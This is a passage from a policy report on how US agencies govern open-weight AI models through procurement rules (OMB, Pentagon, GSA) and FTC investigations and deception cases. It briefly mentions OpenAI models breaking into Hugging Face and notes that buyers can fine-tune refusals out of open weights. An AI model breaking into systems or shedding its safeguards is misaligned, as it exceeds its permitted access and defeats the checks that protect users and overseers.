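The vendor's own results are a weak basis for enforcement. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. OMB also tells agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", which spares the big developers that had already signed. Hickok's main example is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Agencies kept expanding their use of Grok even after it produced conspiratorial claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. White House science adviser Michael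 Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found that the administration had imposed none by March 2026.

### The exemption for free open-source models

A footnote in OMB's guidance exempts LLMs that an agency acquires "pursuant to a free, open-source license". The agency should still check that such a model fits the two principles before using it, but OMB lets the agency decide how. The exemption probably exists because, when an engineer downloads a free model, there is no vendor to sign a clause or fill in a form.

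The exemption depends on how the agency gets the model. If an engineer at the Department of Labor downloads a Qwen model that Alibaba published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, the department needs no disclosures from anyone. If the department instead buys a vendor's search tool built on the same model, it does so under a commercial contract. OMB separately tells agencies to ask about LLMs inside other software, so the vendor would have to produce an acceptable use policy and a model card for a model it didn't train. It could pass on whatever Alibaba had published and describe its own changes.

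OMB does not define "free, open-source license". Apache 2.0 clearly qualifies. A license that requires large companies to negotiate separately, or forbids certain uses, fails the Open Source Initiative's definition even if the download costs nothing. An agency lawyer could read the footnote as covering such a license or as excluding it. The exemption gives no protection from an exclusion order, so a civilian agency can't use it to keep a DeepSeek model.

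The exemption probably matters less than it first appears to, because agencies need engineers and servers to run a model themselves, and many prefer to buy a finished service. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, agency officials described buying AI as a service, where the vendor keeps supplying the outputs. When an agency gets an open-weight model this way, it has a contract with a vendor, so OMB's terms apply. The guidance, including the exemption, expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

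### "Any lawful use" at the Pentagon

OMB's guidance does not apply to national security systems, and the Pentagon set its own condition. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Under this language, vendors could not prohibit any lawful use of their services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) quotes a further instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and interprets the instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Anthropic refused to accept the "any lawful use" condition, which led to its designation as a supply-chain risk.

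The condition requires an open-weight developer to give up much less than a closed one. OpenAI, which reached its own deal with the Pentagon, said it would keep its models in the cloud and run its own filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer has no such controls to give up, and the Pentagon can train the refusals out of its own copy of the model.

Licence terms are the developer's only remaining protection. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. Even a clear prohibition might do little, because 28 U.S.C. § 1498 limits a copyright owner to suing the government for money, so a court could not order the Pentagon to stop. A developer that strongly objects to military use would have to keep its weights private. Developers without strong objections can advertise that their open-weight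 models already meet Hegseth's condition.

Other officials wanted to apply the idea more widely. In May 2026, Government Executive's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* described draft policy language under which the government, not the vendor alone, would determine what uses were lawful and appropriate. By then, GSA had put a similar condition in a draft clause for civilian purchases.

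### GSA's clause, from draft to final text

GSA published its first draft on 6 March 2026. The draft would have required vendors to license their AI to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". Their systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's own policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said this rule would force companies to disable their safety guardrails. The draft also would have restricted contractors to American AI, which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States".

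That restriction would have kept out American open models as well as Chinese ones. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that companies could no longer sell products containing open-source models to the government, because the companies often could not verify where those models came from.

GSA's second draft, in June, was milder. It limited the government's licence to the work in each contract, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports, and it dropped the American-only rule. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it instead required contractors to "maximize" their use of models that were developed and run by a US company, that gave no foreign government the power to compel disclosure of the agency's data, and whose core model was not developed by a company under an adversary government's direction,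 influence or control. The draft allowed some incidental foreign components, such as open-source software.

More than 75 comments followed. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes open-weight models, complained that GSA wanted contractors to pass duties on to publishers that had no relationship with the government and couldn't fulfil them. Nvidia said this would make open models impossible to sell. Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models for agencies, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a model it did not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

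GSA announced the final text of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own purchasing regulation that it can use before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The clause covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. Unlike the contract clause that enforces exclusion orders, it generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally.

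The final text also shows how much a presidential policy can change before it becomes a contract term. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text dropped a ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. OMB's instructions to agencies remain in force alongside the clause.

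The most important change for open models is a set of definitions that determine whether a contractor must pass on to its subcontractors the clause's requirements about a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. The law firm Wiley describes these definitions in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

| Term in the clause | What the public can obtain | Must the contractor pass on the foreign-control terms? |
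|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | Architecture, parameters, code, and the training, validation and testing data | No |
| Open-LLM Component | Open-source software in source-code form | No |
| Open-Weight Model | Parameters, but not the training code and data | Yes |

Most of the well-known open releases belong in the last row. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few capable models whose developer also publishes the training data. GSA's distinction makes some sense, because an outsider with the data and code is more likely to find deliberate manipulation. But few contracting offices could inspect trillions of words, and publishing training data doesn't make a developer any less subject to a foreign government.

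OMB's test for the exemption depends on the model's licence, so a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can qualify. Under GSA's test, which depends on what the developer published, the same model counts only as open-weight.

### What the clause means for Chinese models and open licences

The final clause largely resolves Nvidia's complaint that publishers couldn't comply. It defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies goods or services for the contract and handles government data. Alibaba does neither when an American company downloads Qwen, so it isn't a subcontractor and has nothing to sign. Nvidia had argued for this in its comment: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

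The American companies remain responsible. If a contractor pays a cloud company to run Qwen on an agency's documents, the cloud company handles government data and must accept the foreign-control terms. It can't truthfully state that an American company developed Qwen. If the contractor runs the model itself, it answers to the agency directly. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

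A Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen would be hard to defend under criteria like those in the June draft. Federal regulations list China as a foreign adversary, and a contracting officer could easily conclude that the Chinese government influences Alibaba. A model from the French company Mistral wouldn't meet the preference for American developers, but France isn't on the list, and a duty to "maximize" American models leaves room for exceptions. An American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen is harder to classify, because Alibaba developed nearly all of the model and the American company developed only the last stage.

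According to Wiley, the clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service or click-through agreement from the contractor. But GSA and the contractor can't change a third-party developer's licence. If that licence forbids a use that the agency has bought, the contractor must breach either the contract or the licence, or obtain separate permission. Apache 2.0 and similar licences avoid this problem because they allow any use. The clause therefore favours permissive licences over the more restrictive Chinese ones.

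The contractor must tell the agency within seven days about a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This duty is easier to meet with open weights, because a company running its own copy of the model decides when the file changes. A company that resells access to a closed model may learn of a change only when its customers complain.

### When a vendor drops a model

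Purchasing terms influence companies that would lose money if the sale fell through. Tillipman argues that federal requirements can reach model developers with no government contract, because the contractors that buy from them will demand compliance. This works when the developer earns fees from those contractors, but a developer that gives its weights away loses no revenue when a contractor stops using them.

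The contractor's own choice is a matter of cost. It will drop a model when the federal revenue at risk, multiplied by the chance of enforcement, exceeds the cost of replacing the model:

*chance of enforcement × federal revenue at risk > replacement cost*

Suppose two American vendors have each built a document-search tool on Qwen. Replacing Qwen would cost either vendor $400,000 in engineering and testing, and both estimate a 15 percent chance that an agency will enforce its contract terms. These figures are invented.

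| Invented company | Federal revenue at risk | Expected loss at 15% | Replacement cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor | $4 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Drops Qwen |
| Small vendor | $1 million | $150,000 | $400,000 | Keeps Qwen |
| Developer with no US government sales | $0 | $0 | Not applicable | No reason to change |

The large vendor should switch once it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 10 percent ($400,000 divided by $4 million). The small vendor's threshold is 40 percent. The developer's expected loss stays at zero however strict enforcement becomes.

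Officials can therefore change a vendor's decision without changing the rules. If the large vendor put the chance of enforcement at 5 percent, its expected loss would be $200,000 and it would keep Qwen. If a senior official's speech raised that estimate to 15 percent, the vendor would switch. The Grok episode would have the opposite effect, because vendors that saw no penalties would lower their estimates.

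If a good American open-weight model lowered the switching cost to $120,000, the small vendor would drop Qwen too. This gives officials who want Chinese models out of federal products a reason to support American ones.

The formula counts lost revenue, which overstates the vendor's loss because a vendor that loses a contract also stops paying to serve it. If the large vendor keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it has $1.2 million at stake, and its expected loss falls to $180,000. The formula also omits the False Claims Act's triple damages, which can raise the expected loss, so vendors that have certified something about a model's origin will probably be more cautious than those that have not.

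An American open-weight developer may itself sell federal agencies a hosted version of its model or a support contract, and the agencies can then use that business as leverage over its next release.

### Buying and hosting open models

Agencies can also use their spending to help open models. EFF wants the government to direct its purchasing towards open-source development. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a July 2026 letter defending open weights, arguing in part that they keep customers from depending on a single provider. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December and emphasised lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

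In September 2025, GSA announced an arrangement to help agencies use Meta's Llama models. The models were free, so GSA had no price to negotiate, but it checked their terms against federal requirements so that each agency wouldn't have to. Hickok lists Meta among the vendors on GSA's USAi site. In March 2026, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, agreed to support USAi's evaluations, which could help agencies that can't test an open model themselves.

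An agency will find it harder to support a developer through purchases if the developer gives its model away. An agency that adopts Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model, will spend money on servers, fine-tuning and technical help, but all of that money might go to a cloud company. To help Reflection, the agency would have to buy services from Reflection or pay it to develop something.

Closed developers have also made their products cheap for agencies. xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, and OpenAI charged $1. At those prices, an open model costs an agency more even if the model itself is free, because the agency has to pay for the computers that run it. OpenAI's next agreement, from September 2026, lasts 27 months (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*) and charges agencies a discounted rate based on use. Agencies that use ChatGPT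 heavily now have more reason to find out what running an open model would cost.

GSA's special treatment of fully open models might encourage developers to publish their training data, but the incentive is small. Publishing the data can reveal trade secrets and invite copyright suits. Easier contract terms would justify those risks only for a developer with substantial federal sales.

### Is purchasing a good way to govern AI?

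Supporters can point out that the government has to decide what to buy anyway, and that it has a legitimate interest in whether its software is accurate and who controls it. It can also change a contract clause much faster than Congress can pass a law. Its choices matter because it is such a large buyer. Crowell & Moring called OMB's guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, even though it applies only to what agencies buy.

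Tillipman objects that the public can't see much of what agencies and vendors agree to. The Pentagon reportedly bought some of its AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing regulation and leave the two sides to negotiate their own safeguards. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a social media post that the company's surveillance terms would change, but the full agreement remained unpublished.

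The criticism is weaker for GSA's clause, because GSA published two drafts, held a listening session and changed important terms in response to comments. But it put the final version into effect before the formal rulemaking, and said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

Negotiating with each vendor separately causes another problem, because an agreement binds only those who sign it. Two companies can sell similar models to the government under quite different limits, and the next administration can renegotiate both agreements. A standard clause partly fixes this by giving all vendors on GSA's contracts the same starting terms. Agencies could also learn more from one another. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them, including which contract terms had worked, though all four agreed to start.

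Contractors complain that the government makes them answer for models they can't control. Members of the Coalition for Government Procurement said they could not guarantee a third party's neutrality. This argument is persuasive for a company that resells access to a closed model, but less so for one that chose an open-weight model, runs its own copy and can test or replace it. GSA's final wording, which refers to "reasonable" and "best" efforts, seems a fair compromise if contracting officers apply it sensibly. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

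Purchasing rules don't apply to models nobody sells to the government, which is the hardest objection to answer. OMB's advice to check free models before use covers much of this gap for federal systems, but purchasing rules are poorly suited to limiting what a powerful open-weight model does in the wider world. An attacker who strips the safeguards from Kimi K3 has no federal contract to lose, and a company with no government customers can build on Qwen without being subject to GSA's clause.

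## Investigations and demands for information

The FTC can demand information from a company even if it has never sold anything to the government. Its two main tools are the Section 6(b) order, for studies, and the civil investigative demand, for law-enforcement investigations. Neither requires a developer to change its model, but the answers can lead to a case, and answering can be expensive enough to influence what a company does next.

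### Section 6(b) orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer specific questions in writing. The commissioners vote on each set of orders, and they don't need to suspect any recipient of breaking the law. They can ask for documents that support the answers, but they can't use Section 6(b) to make an executive testify.

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get White House approval before it asks ten or more companies the same questions. Approval can take months, so the FTC tends to question nine companies or fewer. Within that limit, a study of open-weight models could cover the leading American developers and one or two hosting companies, but not the many companies that build products on the models.

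A company that objects can petition the Commission to limit or cancel the order, usually within 20 days. If the Commission refuses and the company still doesn't answer, the FTC can send it a notice of default. A daily fine begins 30 days later, though the government has to sue to collect it.

The FTC usually publishes a report after analysing the answers, which can take years (Fortune, 2024). It can't publish trade secrets, but its lawyers can use anything they learn to open an investigation or support an existing one. In 2022 the FTC began a Section 6(b) study of pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. It published interim findings in July 2024 and brought a case against the three largest managers over insulin prices two months later. An AI study could also lead to a case if, for example, a developer's answers contradicted what it had told the public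 about its safety testing.

### Civil investigative demands

A civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1, the demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that may apply. A single commissioner can sign one if the full Commission has already passed a resolution authorising that kind of investigation. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services. One commissioner could therefore send a demand to an open-weight developer without a new vote.

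A company that receives an FTC demand usually starts by negotiating with the agency's staff, who may agree to narrow the questions. It can then petition the Commission to limit or cancel the demand. The petition becomes public, which may deter a company that wants to keep the investigation from its investors. If the Commission rejects the petition, the company can still refuse to comply. The FTC must then ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company faces penalties only if it disobeys the court.

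Judges seldom side with the company. The Supreme Court has said that the FTC may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law, as Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026) notes. The foundation opposes broad agency powers, but its description of the law is accurate.

The FTC keeps the material confidential, although it can share it with other law-enforcement agencies and Congress can obtain it. An investigation may end without public action, or it may lead to a settlement or a lawsuit. A lawsuit is a weaker threat since the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency can't use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, its usual route to federal court, to recover consumers' money. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts the ruling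 but notes that the agency had relied on that section for most consumer refunds in fraud cases over four decades. A developer that gives its weights away may have taken no money from consumers, so it would worry more about an order governing its future conduct.

### What the AI inquiries have asked and produced

The FTC began its first major investigation of a language-model developer in July 2023, when it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. The agency asked how the company trained and tested its models, how it handled false statements about real people, and about a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users other people's payment details. More than two years later, Claims Journal (2025) still described the investigation as active, and the FTC had announced no charges.

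In January 2024 the FTC voted 3–0 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and gave them 45 days to respond. The FTC said it was seeking the agreements themselves, the reasons behind them, any rights they gave the cloud companies over governance or product releases, and whatever the companies had told other governments about these subjects. In a report a year later, FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could limit rivals' access to computing power and engineers. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

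The FTC began its next study, on children who use chatbots as companions, in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists the recipients as Google, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. They had to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots and limited children's use of them. Mintz (2025) adds that the FTC asked how they made money from users' engagement and how they approved the characters that chatbots play. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published open-weight models by then, but the FTC asked only about chatbots the companies ran themselves.

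The 2026 investigation goes further because it may lead directly to a case. The FTC opened it in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. A senior official called it industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

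On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing materials would let the FTC compare the companies' advertising with their conduct, as it must in a deception case. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the FTC did not name them.

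An FTC official told the New York Post that existing law was sufficient and that the agency wasn't asking the companies to stop or change anything, according to a Chinese-language account by 杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*. Anthropic nevertheless warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. A company that expects the FTC to object to a feature may remove it before the agency reaches a conclusion.

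No FTC inquiry into the release of an open-weight model was publicly known as of early December 2026, though one could exist because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential. The closest public precedent for questioning a developer about published weights came from the Senate in 2023.

### The senators' letter about LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a download that anyone could share. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread.

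On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA's weights to leak and had done too little to prevent misuse. As an example, they said LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. The senators asked Meta to explain by 15 June what risk assessment it had carried out before the release and what it had done since the leak.

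The two senators' letter created no legal duty to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena and go to court if the recipient ignores it, but the senators could only embarrass Meta, call for legislation, or invite Zuckerberg to a hearing.

Meta had already defended its approach in March, when it said that it would keep sharing models with researchers and that its release strategy balanced openness with responsibility. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, it released Llama 2 more openly, letting anyone who accepted the licence get the weights and most companies use the model commercially at no charge. Meta also published a list of prohibited uses, a guide for developers, and an account of how it had tested and trained the model for safety.

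The senators may have encouraged Meta to document its safety work more fully, though Meta would have had good reason to do that anyway before a commercial release. They did not persuade it to keep its next weights private. A subpoena could have produced Meta's internal risk assessments, which might have helped other agencies, but it could not have recovered LLaMA. By June, developers had built many derivative models from it, including Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600.

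### Questions for an open-weight developer

The FTC would need to ask an open-weight developer different questions than it would ask a company that runs a chatbot. A chatbot company can search its logs for harmful conversations and change its filters the same day, but an open-weight developer's most useful records concern what it knew before it published the model.

| Subject | What the FTC could ask | What an American developer could supply |
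|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Which dangerous abilities did you test for, and who saw the results? | Test reports, internal messages and drafts of public documents |
| Removable safeguards | How much data and computing does it take to train the model to stop refusing? | Results of its own attempts, if it made any |
| Known misuse | What reports of harm have you received, and how did you respond? | Complaints, and logs from any service it runs itself |
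| Training data | Where did the data come from, and does it include other models' outputs? | Dataset records, supplier contracts and account histories |

The question about safeguards is the most specific to open weights, and a developer can answer it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company concluded that even this version did not reach its own policy's threshold for high risk. The FTC could ask another developer whether it had run a similar test and, if the result was bad, why it published the weights.

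Misuse is much harder to investigate this way. The developer can't see how other people use their copies of a model, so it may truthfully report very few incidents even if criminals use the model every day. Download counts don't help much, since a single download can supply thousands of users or none.

These questions could also discourage testing, because a developer that tests its model and finds a problem creates a document that the FTC can later demand. The agency could reduce this effect by treating a lack of testing as a concern in itself. It would have to be careful with small developers, which may not be able to afford the tests that OpenAI ran.

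The FTC Act applies mainly to companies that operate for profit. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes the OLMo models, could therefore argue that the FTC has no power to regulate its releases. Even if the FTC couldn't sue an organisation, it can still send it a civil investigative demand as a witness, which may explain the agency's interest in METR.

### What an agency can't learn from a company abroad

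Suppose the FTC sent the questions in the table to Moonshot in Beijing. The statute on civil investigative demands allows the agency to serve them abroad, and a US court could order Moonshot to comply if the company had sufficient ties to the United States. If Moonshot ignored the order, the court could fine it, but the government probably couldn't collect the money. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so a Moonshot executive who cooperated might break Chinese law.

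The FTC therefore couldn't enforce its questions about pre-release tests, training data or internal messages about known misuse, because the evidence is in China. It could still question American companies that deal with the model. A host has download records and complaints, and a business user knows what went wrong in its own product, but neither can say what a Chinese developer knew when it published the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee took this approach when it questioned American companies about their use of Chinese models. In February 2025, Texas's attorney general similarly demanded documents about DeepSeek's app from Apple and Google.

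China's government can ask Chinese developers for information. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026. But the regulator was concerned about data that may have reached Anthropic from the two companies, rather than the risks their models pose to Americans, and it has no obligation to share its findings with the FTC.

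Even a cooperative developer would probably answer too late to affect a release. The FTC's study of AI partnerships took about a year, and a developer might replace its model twice in that time.

### The cost of answering

An investigation can put pressure on a company even if the FTC never brings a case. Lawyers have to collect and review documents, and executives have to prepare for testimony. Americans for Prosperity Foundation quotes a 2017 report in which the American Bar Association's antitrust lawyers said some companies had incurred "astronomical costs" responding to broad demands. Those lawyers represent the companies that receive the demands, so they have a reason to emphasise the burden, but legal fees are harder for a small company to absorb.

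If an open-weight start-up with $5 million in annual revenue had to review 300,000 emails and files at $2 each, it would spend $600,000, or 12 percent of its revenue, before anyone testified. The same bill would be negligible for a developer the size of OpenAI. The start-up might respond by delaying its next release or publishing a smaller model, even though the FTC had asked for neither. It might also keep its next weights private if its lawyers thought that publication had attracted the FTC's attention.

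Investors and customers add to the pressure. The October demands to Anthropic became public just before its share sale, when uncertainty about the company's legal position could affect the price. Curi reports that Anthropic had told investors it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The force announced new incident-reporting duties for AI companies the week before the demands went out, and a company in a dispute with the White House might reasonably wonder whether the two are connected.

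An investigation can still be proper. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and a consumer protection agency needs to ask about incidents like that. The legal problem arises when officials use a demand for information to punish a company for something it said.

### Media Matters and retaliatory demands

The leading recent test of such a demand involved Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that the social network X had placed companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also demanded information from Media Matters, but federal courts blocked their demands as probably retaliatory.

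The FTC sent Media Matters its own 16-page demand on 20 May 2025, seeking twenty categories of material, including the organization's editorial methods, budgets and communications with groups that track misinformation. The agency said it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain sites. The statute requires such a demand to state the suspected violation and the law involved, but this one stated neither. Media Matters asked the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and the agency refused.

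A company normally has to wait for the FTC to seek enforcement before it can challenge a demand in court. Media Matters sued without waiting, and on 15 August District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued. On 23 October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave her injunction in place (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). The majority reasoned that Media Matters was already suffering harm to its speech. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its staff had avoided some reporting about the FTC. If it had to wait for an enforcement suit that might never come, the FTC could keep causing that harm without a judge reviewing the demand.

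To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. The FTC contested only the third point at that stage. The majority found enough evidence that the speech caused the action for a preliminary ruling. Before he became chairman, Ferguson had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and had spoken of progressives "fighting disinformation". He then hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth". The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, thought the evidence was too weak.

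The appeals court never issued a final decision. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a different panel heard argument on 13 April 2026 and was sceptical of the FTC's position. Within days the agency withdrew the demand, telling the court that settlements with three advertising companies had resolved the issues behind its investigation. Media Matters replied that the agency was trying to avoid a ruling against it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*. The FTC also dropped its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which had also sued.

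The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Under the settlement, the FTC promised not to issue a similar demand, and each side paid its own costs (Bensur, *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"*, 2026). Media Matters had kept the agency from enforcing the demand, but it had spent almost a year in litigation.

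The October 2025 order is therefore the appeals court's most recent reasoning on the dispute, though the judges who wrote it called the ruling preliminary and the facts probably unique. It still helps others who receive FTC demands, because it shows that a court can hear a retaliation claim before the agency tries to enforce a demand. The Supreme Court strengthened the case for such early challenges in April 2026, when it unanimously recognised in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that a subpoena can itself harm First Amendment rights.

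An open-weight developer could use the same argument if it received a broad demand soon after criticising the administration's AI policy, particularly if officials had publicly linked the two. Its case would be much weaker if the FTC cited Section 5, described a specific incident and asked about the model's safety tests. Most developers would then negotiate how many documents to provide and comply with the demand. The demand wouldn't prevent them from publishing another model in the meantime.

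## Acting against misleading claims

An open-weight developer can break the law through its advertising even if publishing the model was legal. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, and the ban covers what a company says about a model. An American business that builds a product on Chinese weights is therefore responsible for its own claims, even if the FTC can't act against the developer.

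### Deception and unfairness

The test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress, and it has three elements. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

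The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) points out that the company's motive doesn't matter either. The agency presumes that express claims and most claims about safety, performance or cost are material. It generally ignores puffery, such as obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

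Omissions are harder to challenge because they are deceptive only if they leave a false impression that the missing fact would have corrected. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, a developer can lawfully leave out some useful facts.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if they involve no false statement. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The last condition makes it hard to call the release of a general-purpose open-weight model unfair, because the FTC would have to count the benefits to everyone who uses the model lawfully.

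### Free downloads and expert users

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce", which can include practices involving free products. In 2013 the FTC settled with the maker of a free flashlight app that had shared users' locations with advertising networks without properly telling them. Llama and Kimi are free to download, but most large open-weight developers also sell something, such as hosted access to the same model, and a claim that attracts customers to it affects commerce. A student who posts a fine-tuned model as a hobby probably falls outside Section 5.

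The FTC must also consider whether a statement is commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than other speech. A policy statement by the FTC (2016) cites factors from its 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which had paid newspapers to print an essay about smoking research. The factors include whether the text discusses a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive. A launch announcement that compares a model with its rivals is clearly commercial. A technical paper about the same model has a better claim to protection as science, but the developer weakens that claim if it quotes the paper in an advertisement.

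Many of the people who download weights are engineers. When a company aims a claim at a specialist group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception gives the example of drug advertisements written for doctors. Engineers know that benchmark scores depend on test conditions, and they can try a free model before relying on it. The statement also says the agency will look closely before suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, since the sellers have little to gain from lying.

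Engineers can't tell from a model's weights what the training cost or whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities before release. The buyer may not be an engineer, either. A bank's purchasing manager might choose a support tool because the vendor's website calls it "safety tested", without ever seeing the model's documentation. The FTC protects businesses as well as individuals, and some of its AI cases concern claims made to small companies.

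### The FTC's cases on AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases as "Operation AI Comply". Three were against schemes that promised easy earnings from AI, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The other two concerned DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, which sold a writing assistant. The agency has kept bringing such cases under President Trump. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), it pursues false statements about AI products but avoids restricting the products themselves.

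| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot could do a lawyer's work | It never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 payment and an order in January 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Online shops using its AI software would earn a guaranteed income | Customers lost more than $15 million | Proposed ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
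| IntelliVision | It trained its face recognition on millions of faces, and the product had no racial or gender bias | It used about 100,000 people's faces and altered copies of them, and lacked evidence on bias | Order in January 2025 against unsupported claims |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98.3% accurate | It was right 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing | Order in August 2025 against unsupported claims |
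| Air AI | Its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff, and buyers would profit | Many buyers didn't recover what they had paid | Proposed ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment |
| Three sellers of "Active Listening" | AI used conversations near smart devices to target advertisements | They resold email lists and used no voice data | Proposed payments of $880,000, $25,000 and $25,000 |

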